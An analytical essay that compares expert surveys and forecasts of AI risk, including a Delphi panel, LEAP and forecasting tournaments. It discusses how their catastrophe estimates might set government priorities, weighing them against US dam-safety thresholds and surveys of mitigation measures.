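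Timing, by contrast, would tend to raise LEAP's figure, because its experts answered at least six months after the Delphi panel, when AI systems could do more.

These differences overlap, so their effects can't be subtracted one at a time. Together they could easily explain a threefold gap, and accumulated losses, intangible harms and the use of a mean probably explain most of it. The two panels may have very similar expectations for the next five years.

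### Checks against forecasters

Saeri and colleagues write that their panel's judgements agree with estimates from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". In support, they cite only the Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

Agreement within a factor of ten is a very easy test when probabilities are this high. If Metaculus users estimate 40%, any figure from 4% to 100% passes. All 24 risks in the Delphi study had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under either scenario, so none could have failed. The Metaculus median had also risen from 25% to 40% in less than a year.

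The question also covers different events. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only disasters in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly, not those caused by human orders or negligent monitoring. This excludes nearly everything in the Delphi study's category of weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison shows that people outside the panel expect large harms from AI fairly soon, but it is little help in judging whether 21.5% is three times too high.

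Samotsvety's forecast is a better check because it uses the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths. If the yearly risk is constant, its 9.7% over ten years is equivalent to about 5% over five, roughly a quarter of the Delphi panel's 21.5%. The panel's estimate could be higher because it also counts financial and intangible harms, or because the panel's members were more worried than Samotsvety's forecasters.

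Saeri and colleagues are more cautious about comparisons with forecasting tournaments. They say comparison is difficult because the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, which made its estimates for 2030 lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%.

The tournament's other results allow a rough test of this explanation. Extinction means ten times as many deaths as the loss of a tenth of humanity, and for 2100 the experts gave it a probability four times lower (3% instead of 12%). The superforecasters' probability was 5.6 times lower (0.38% instead of 2.13%). Reducing the number of deaths from 800 million to 1 million takes nearly three tenfold steps. If the probability rises by the same factor at each step, the experts' 0.35% becomes about 20%, almost the same as the Delphi panel's figure, while the superforecasters' 0.01% becomes only 1.5%.

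This extrapolates far beyond the data, because extinction may be much harder to cause than the death toll alone suggests. Still, it seems the threshold could explain most of the gap between the Delphi panel and the tournament's experts, but not the gap between the panel and the superforecasters. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT existed and might give a higher estimate now.

Another doubt is what "from AI" means. In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the Delphi results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate it with every risk because it is becoming part of everything.

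The Delphi study can't show how much harm AI adds because it didn't ask the panel about the same harms without AI. For example, if cybercrime gangs would steal $100 billion over five years without AI, and all of them start using chatbots, an expert could attribute the whole sum to AI even if the chatbots made no difference.

For the largest disasters, LEAP offers some evidence against Grilo's suggestion. The experts' median estimate of the total risk by 2100 rises from nearly 7% to 15% with rapid AI progress. If AI were only being blamed for existing dangers, rapid progress would raise its share of the total but not the total itself. Grilo's doubt remains serious for harms on the scale of $100 billion.

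### What the surveys agree on

Cyberattacks rank near the top in surveys with very different designs. LEAP's forecasters named them, along with AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, as the most likely sources of a major harm event. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest mean severity and came first in the vote on top concerns. In the small Cybernews poll, the most common answer about the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use, which included cyberattacks and biological weapons.

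The surveys agree less about weapons. The Delphi study put weapons and cyberattacks in one category, so its ranking can't separate them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's forecasters placed military systems just below cyberattacks, but put deliberate human use of AI as a weapon in a lower tier. About seven in ten of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses.

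Experts also expect more risk from faster progress or more capable systems. LEAP's experts put the risk of global catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 about five times as high under rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study, the experts' median chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic rose when they assumed that AI could match expert virologists. Of the 46 experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. In SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, risk also rose with AI capability in seven of nine scenarios, although a language model supplied most of those estimates. However, AI Impacts' respondents were divided on whether AI development should slow down.

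Experts disagree most about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues found that most of their experts expected harm in the middle of the scale and differed mainly over catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. In the institute's 2023 debates, sceptics and concerned participants began with estimates of existential risk that differed 250-fold. Shared training in forecasting doesn't remove these disagreements. Samotsvety's forecasters could start from the past century's two world wars when estimating the chance of a war that kills more than a million people, and their answers ranged from 20% to 40%. Their answers for AI, which had no such precedent, ranged from 1% to 40%.

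## From survey results to governance priorities

A government that accepted every estimate in these surveys would still have to decide which risk to work on first, because several reasonable rules turn the same estimates into different priorities. The Delphi study has the best data for trying out these rules.

### One set of answers, several orders

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international risk management standard. Under the standard, as they describe it, organisations should rank risks by likelihood times impact, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

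Mean severity is the study's nearest equivalent to expected harm, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget. If a minister split $100 million between dangerous capabilities (3.49) and false information (3.44) in proportion to their mean severity scores, they would get $50.4 million and $49.6 million. If she used the probability of catastrophe instead, they would get about $63 million and $37 million. Because the severity scale starts at 1, a risk that every expert considered harmless would still get more than a quarter as much money as dangerous capabilities.

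The table compares five risks on the study's main measures. The 17% for environmental harm is PPC Land's figure.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 26.8% |
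| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 23.5% |
| Environmental harm | At most 3.44 | 17% | 12% | 5 | At most 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | At most 21.6% |

A government could instead set a limit of tolerable risk and act on every risk above it. This divides risks into two groups without ranking them, and the result depends heavily on where the limit is. Under business as usual, a limit of 5% covers all 24 risks, 10% covers 18, and 20% covers only dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

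Another approach is to look at the risk left over after mitigation. If organisations are going to take the cheap and obvious precautions anyway, public money should go to whatever those precautions don't fix. By this measure, environmental harm rises to tie for first at 12%, while competitive dynamics drops to 7%, well below the top group. Saeri and colleagues trace much of the persistent risk to economic and political structures, such as economies of scale in computing and the advantages of already having the best models. They argue that competition policy and labour protections can do more to address these structures than a developer's safety team can.

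But this rule only makes sense if the precautions happen. The 7% for competitive dynamics depends on somebody making an effort to restrain the race between AI developers. If every government takes the 7% to mean that racing is under control and spends its money elsewhere, the relevant figure is still 16.6%. The evidence that environmental harm now ranks first is also thin, since only 34 experts claimed expertise in it and it leads power centralisation by one percentage point.

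An economist would probably prefer to ask how much risk each dollar removes. By that measure, competitive dynamics looks like one of the best places to spend, because its probability of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points, but the study does not estimate costs. If taking ten points off competitive dynamics cost $5 billion and taking five points off environmental harm cost $1 billion, the minister would get two points per billion dollars from the first and five from the second. Saeri and colleagues note that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate may call for other measures, such as restricting deployment or helping society adapt.

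Considering one risk at a time also undervalues measures that reduce many risks at once. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, produce disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a safeguard built into the model could reduce all three risks. Slowing a race between developers might do the same. Ranking measures instead of risks would capture these combined benefits.

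Finally, a government could follow the experts' vote on their top concerns, which put weapons and cyberattacks first and power centralisation second. The researchers asked experts for three choices partly because officials often have to choose among competing priorities similarly. The vote is easy to explain to the public, but it doesn't show how much harm any action would prevent.

Two risks rank high under every rule: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. They have the highest probabilities of catastrophe before and after mitigation, two of the three largest falls in that probability, and places in the top five of the vote. A government can therefore start work on these two before choosing a rule, but it needs a rule to decide whether racing between companies matters more than data centres' energy use.

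### Is a 10% chance intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues argue that "many" risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would probably trigger compulsory mitigation. In the paper's conclusion they write "most" instead of "many", and MIT's web page has "most established". They cite two documents in support, both about American dams: the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) and an account of the reasoning behind similar guidelines at the US Army Corps of Engineers.

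The Bureau of Reclamation is the federal agency responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm. It compares each dam's estimated yearly chance of failure with a threshold that depends on how many people would die:

| Deaths if the dam fails | Threshold for the yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
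| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year if the risk is constant. That is roughly 21,000 times the agency's threshold for its deadliest dams. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe can mean a million deaths.

The 10% is only expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues offer it as a reference level, not an objective threshold. The dam figures are partly opinion too, since the agency gets most of its probabilities by expert elicitation, but its experts have much more information to work from than any panel on AI. For a particular dam, they describe how water might get through the rock and carry the foundation away, then estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. To estimate deaths, they can draw on about 60 past floods.

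Still, the conclusion would hold even if the Delphi panel were badly wrong. If only one in a hundred of its catastrophes involved a million deaths, and the rest were financial losses or damage to institutions, the yearly chance of a million deaths would be about 0.02%, still 200 times the agency's threshold. Far more sceptical forecasts also exceed it. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 under slow progress, which is nearly 180 times the threshold when spread over the period. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave 0.01% by 2030, or about 12 times the threshold. Both groups were forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity, rather than a million people. These forecasts are the best argument for the authors' claim because they don't depend on trusting the Delphi panel.

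One good counterargument is that the Bureau of Reclamation applies its thresholds to one dam at a time, whereas the Delphi panel judged a kind of risk from all the world's AI systems. If all 360 dams had a yearly failure chance of exactly 1 in a million, there would be about a 0.036% chance of at least one failing in a given year. The Delphi study's 10% is still nearly 60 times that, but the forecasts from LEAP and the superforecasters would now fall below it.

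The agency also justifies its basic threshold of 1 in 10,000 by comparing it with an individual's overall risk of death. The average American has about a 0.9% chance of dying in any year, so living below a dam at the threshold adds very little. The AI risk would easily pass that test, because a 2.1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million of the world's 8 billion people adds about 1 in 380,000 to the average person's yearly risk of death. The Delphi figure looks intolerable only if a million deaths at once are worse, or more important to prevent, than the same expected number of deaths spread over time. The agency does hold dams that could cause mass casualties to a higher standard, and most governments probably see disasters the same way. But whether to give mass-casualty events extra weight is a value judgment that governments can't settle with a survey of probabilities.

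A more damaging problem is that the agency doesn't use its thresholds as the argument requires. It makes no claim about what failure threshold is tolerable in general or what risks society should accept. It also says that an estimate above the guideline isn't enough to justify action, because both are inexact. Engineers have to write an argument that reconciles the estimate with the dam's design, condition and performance. If the estimated risk is fairly high but the engineers have little confidence in it, they would normally give the dam a "moderate" priority, the fourth of five levels, and start by gathering more information.

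The agency uses "confidence" to mean roughly how unlikely it is that new information would change whether the risk appears to be above or below the guideline. A very uncertain estimate can therefore still inspire confidence if its whole plausible range is on one side of the guideline. Someone who thinks the AI estimates may be ten times too high should still be confident that the risk exceeds the dam threshold. But someone who thinks nobody knows how to estimate such risks should not be confident, and would want more research before imposing costly rules.

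British regulators use "intolerable" more strictly. The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as chemical works, divides risks into three regions. Companies must reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". A risk in the middle region is tolerable if they have made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The lowest risks are broadly acceptable if the company follows good practice. An official who hears that a 10% risk is "intolerable" might think that AI companies must spend almost anything to reduce it, or only that someone should study it carefully and write a report.

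People who run dams would be alarmed by numbers like these, as the paper says, but its claim about "most frameworks" rests on only two sets of American dam guidelines. The comparison also doesn't help the minister decide which of the 24 risks to address first, because all of them are intolerable in both scenarios if that standard applies. Even the 5% chance that remained for every risk under pragmatic mitigations is about 1% a year, or 10,000 times the threshold for the deadliest dams.

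### Surveys that ask what to do

A few researchers have asked experts about remedies instead of risks. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 people about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. They had started with a list of 37, which 15 people at a conference rated in June 2024. The 76 respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination.

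| Measure | Share agreeing that it would work, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how companies test for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
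| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% |

With 76 respondents, chance could move a figure of 70% by about ten points in either direction, so the order of the top few measures means little. The more informative result is that so many measures got majority support for all four risks, which suggests that governments can sometimes choose a measure without first agreeing on which risk is worst. For example, a minister worried about bioweapons and a colleague worried about elections could both vote for incident reporting.

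Respondents also picked the ten measures they would most like to see adopted together. Nearly two-thirds of respondents chose independent audits. Banning high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher here than when each measure was considered on its own, perhaps because a ban is more useful when other measures help to enforce it. At least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

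These results are encouraging partly because Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator was overseeing them. This sensibly separated the merits of audits from the skill of auditors, but a real government has to rely on the auditors available. In their comments, experts worried about auditors' independence and the lack of standard tests, and some doubted that audits could deal with long-term or complex risks. One feared that incident reports would overwhelm officials with information.

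Industry experts, who are best placed to spot practical problems, were also scarce. They made up 17% of the 303 experts invited but 8% of those who replied. The survey dates from two years ago, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Today's systems act for longer without supervision, so experts might now think differently about measures such as filtering.

The share of experts who agree that a measure would reduce a risk doesn't show how large a reduction they expect. Suppose 90% agree that incident reporting would reduce a risk, but the average expected reduction across all experts is only 5%. Another measure might have the support of only 60%, who expect it to halve the risk, while the other 40% expect it to do nothing. The average expected reduction is then 30%, six times as large, but ranking the measures by agreement would still put incident reporting first.

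The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study came closer to what a minister needs because its experts estimated the probability of a deadly epidemic with and without particular safeguards. A minister who also knew what the safeguards cost could calculate the reduction in risk per dollar.

A newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the effects of six policies, and then to say separately whether they supported each one. The forecasts covered economic growth and the share of adults working or looking for work.

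Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income, and 13.7% supported a government job guarantee. The public supported both targeted measures like retraining and the two broader ones. The economists still expect large effects if AI progress is rapid, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. The survey's experts attribute about half of such a fall, around 10 million jobs, to AI.

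This matters for the Delphi study's category of inequality and unemployment, for which experts still estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. Agreement that the category is a priority would not settle what a government should do about it. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore leave much of the policy disagreement unresolved.

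### What governments have done with such numbers

Governments use expert elicitation to set priorities, for example in dam safety. At the Bureau of Reclamation, specialists estimate the chances of failure, engineers propose a decision with written reasons, and managers accept or reject it. Each dam then gets one of five priority ratings. In theory the riskiest dams get money first, but the agency doesn't rely on the numbers alone, because it can't expect estimates for different dams to be fully consistent. The Delphi ranking has the same weakness, since different experts rated different risks, and nobody has yet added the written argument that the dam engineers would require.

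Clear evidence that a survey of AI risk has changed a government's decision is much harder to find than citations, seminars and shared staff, which show only that officials could have known about the results. Karger and colleagues, for instance, thank people at the US Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy, for feedback at a seminar. This shows that some officials heard the forecasts and had opinions about them, but not that any official budget projection changed.

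In Europe, the law seems mostly to have influenced the surveys, rather than the reverse. Uuk and colleagues based their four categories on the examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI in the EU's 2024 AI Act. They hoped their results would inform the code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author, also worked on the code, though the paper says that the study began earlier and was entirely unrelated. None of this shows whether the survey changed the code's contents. The Delphi study didn't, since it came out in June 2026 and the code dates from 2025.

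Officials have also taken part in the surveys. The Delphi panel included staff from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT. They may well take the results back to their institutes, but a result that officials helped to produce can also look like outside support for what they already thought.

The law and these surveys measure different things, so even a willing government would have trouble using the results directly. Under the AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Act defines the risks themselves by their reach and their effects on things like public health, security and fundamental rights, without specifying a number of deaths or a sum of money. LEAP's 50 deaths and the Delphi study's million deaths are therefore both compatible with the Act, and a regulator cannot tell from a 62% or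 a 21.5% chance whether a particular company has broken the law. A survey designed for European regulators could instead ask experts to compare the risk from models just above the training threshold with the risk from models just below it.

### Whose priorities

Critics of these surveys rightly say that any ranking of harms embeds values. The Delphi scale had to put deaths, financial losses and democratic collapse on the same five levels, and it left out animals. But a government that ignored the surveys would still have to weigh such harms against each other, probably without recording how it did so. The researchers' trade-offs and the experts' answers are public, so anyone who dislikes the averages can recalculate them. However, there is no way to calculate from those answers how the experts would have responded on a different scale.

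The experts' own backgrounds are harder to correct for. Among the Delphi panellists who gave a region, 17 were in Asia, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. Reweighting the sample by population wouldn't work, because Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and its two panellists would get nearly a fifth of the votes. The only real solution is to recruit more people there. The imbalance probably matters less for engineered pandemics, which would spread everywhere, than for unemployment or surveillance, where a rich democracy's experience may be a poor guide to other countries'.

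Some organisations that fund this research or employ the researchers have an interest in the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and employs two of the paper's contributing authors, and the panel named finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors. There is little reason for suspicion here, because two people could hardly have changed the result of a 272-member panel, which also rated national security just as vulnerable even though that sector did not fund the study. Uuk and colleagues found wide support for stricter control of AI, and half of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for it. The low response rate to their survey is a bigger worry, because people who think such measures are pointless may have chosen not to rate 27 of them.

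Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for Karger and colleagues' survey and for the 2023 debates between sceptics and concerned experts. The sceptics' median in those debates ended at 0.12%, too low to help a funder that wanted to frighten people. Funders probably have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over the answers, since a foundation that cares about extinction will fund research on it.

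That makes the risks nobody asked about the most serious problem, since reweighting cannot recover answers to missing questions. The Delphi study's list came from 74 earlier frameworks, so the panel would not have considered a danger missing from all of them. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts can picture a catastrophe more easily for attacks than for slow social change, which would lower the ranking of slow changes even though they are on the list.

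Uuk and colleagues partly dealt with this by inviting experts to propose measures that weren't on the list. Dam engineers go further and work out how a particular dam might fail before they estimate probabilities. The Bureau of Reclamation also revises what it looks for. After decades of assessments that concentrated on failures, it told staff in its 2022 guidelines to start considering dangerous incidents in which the dam doesn't fail.
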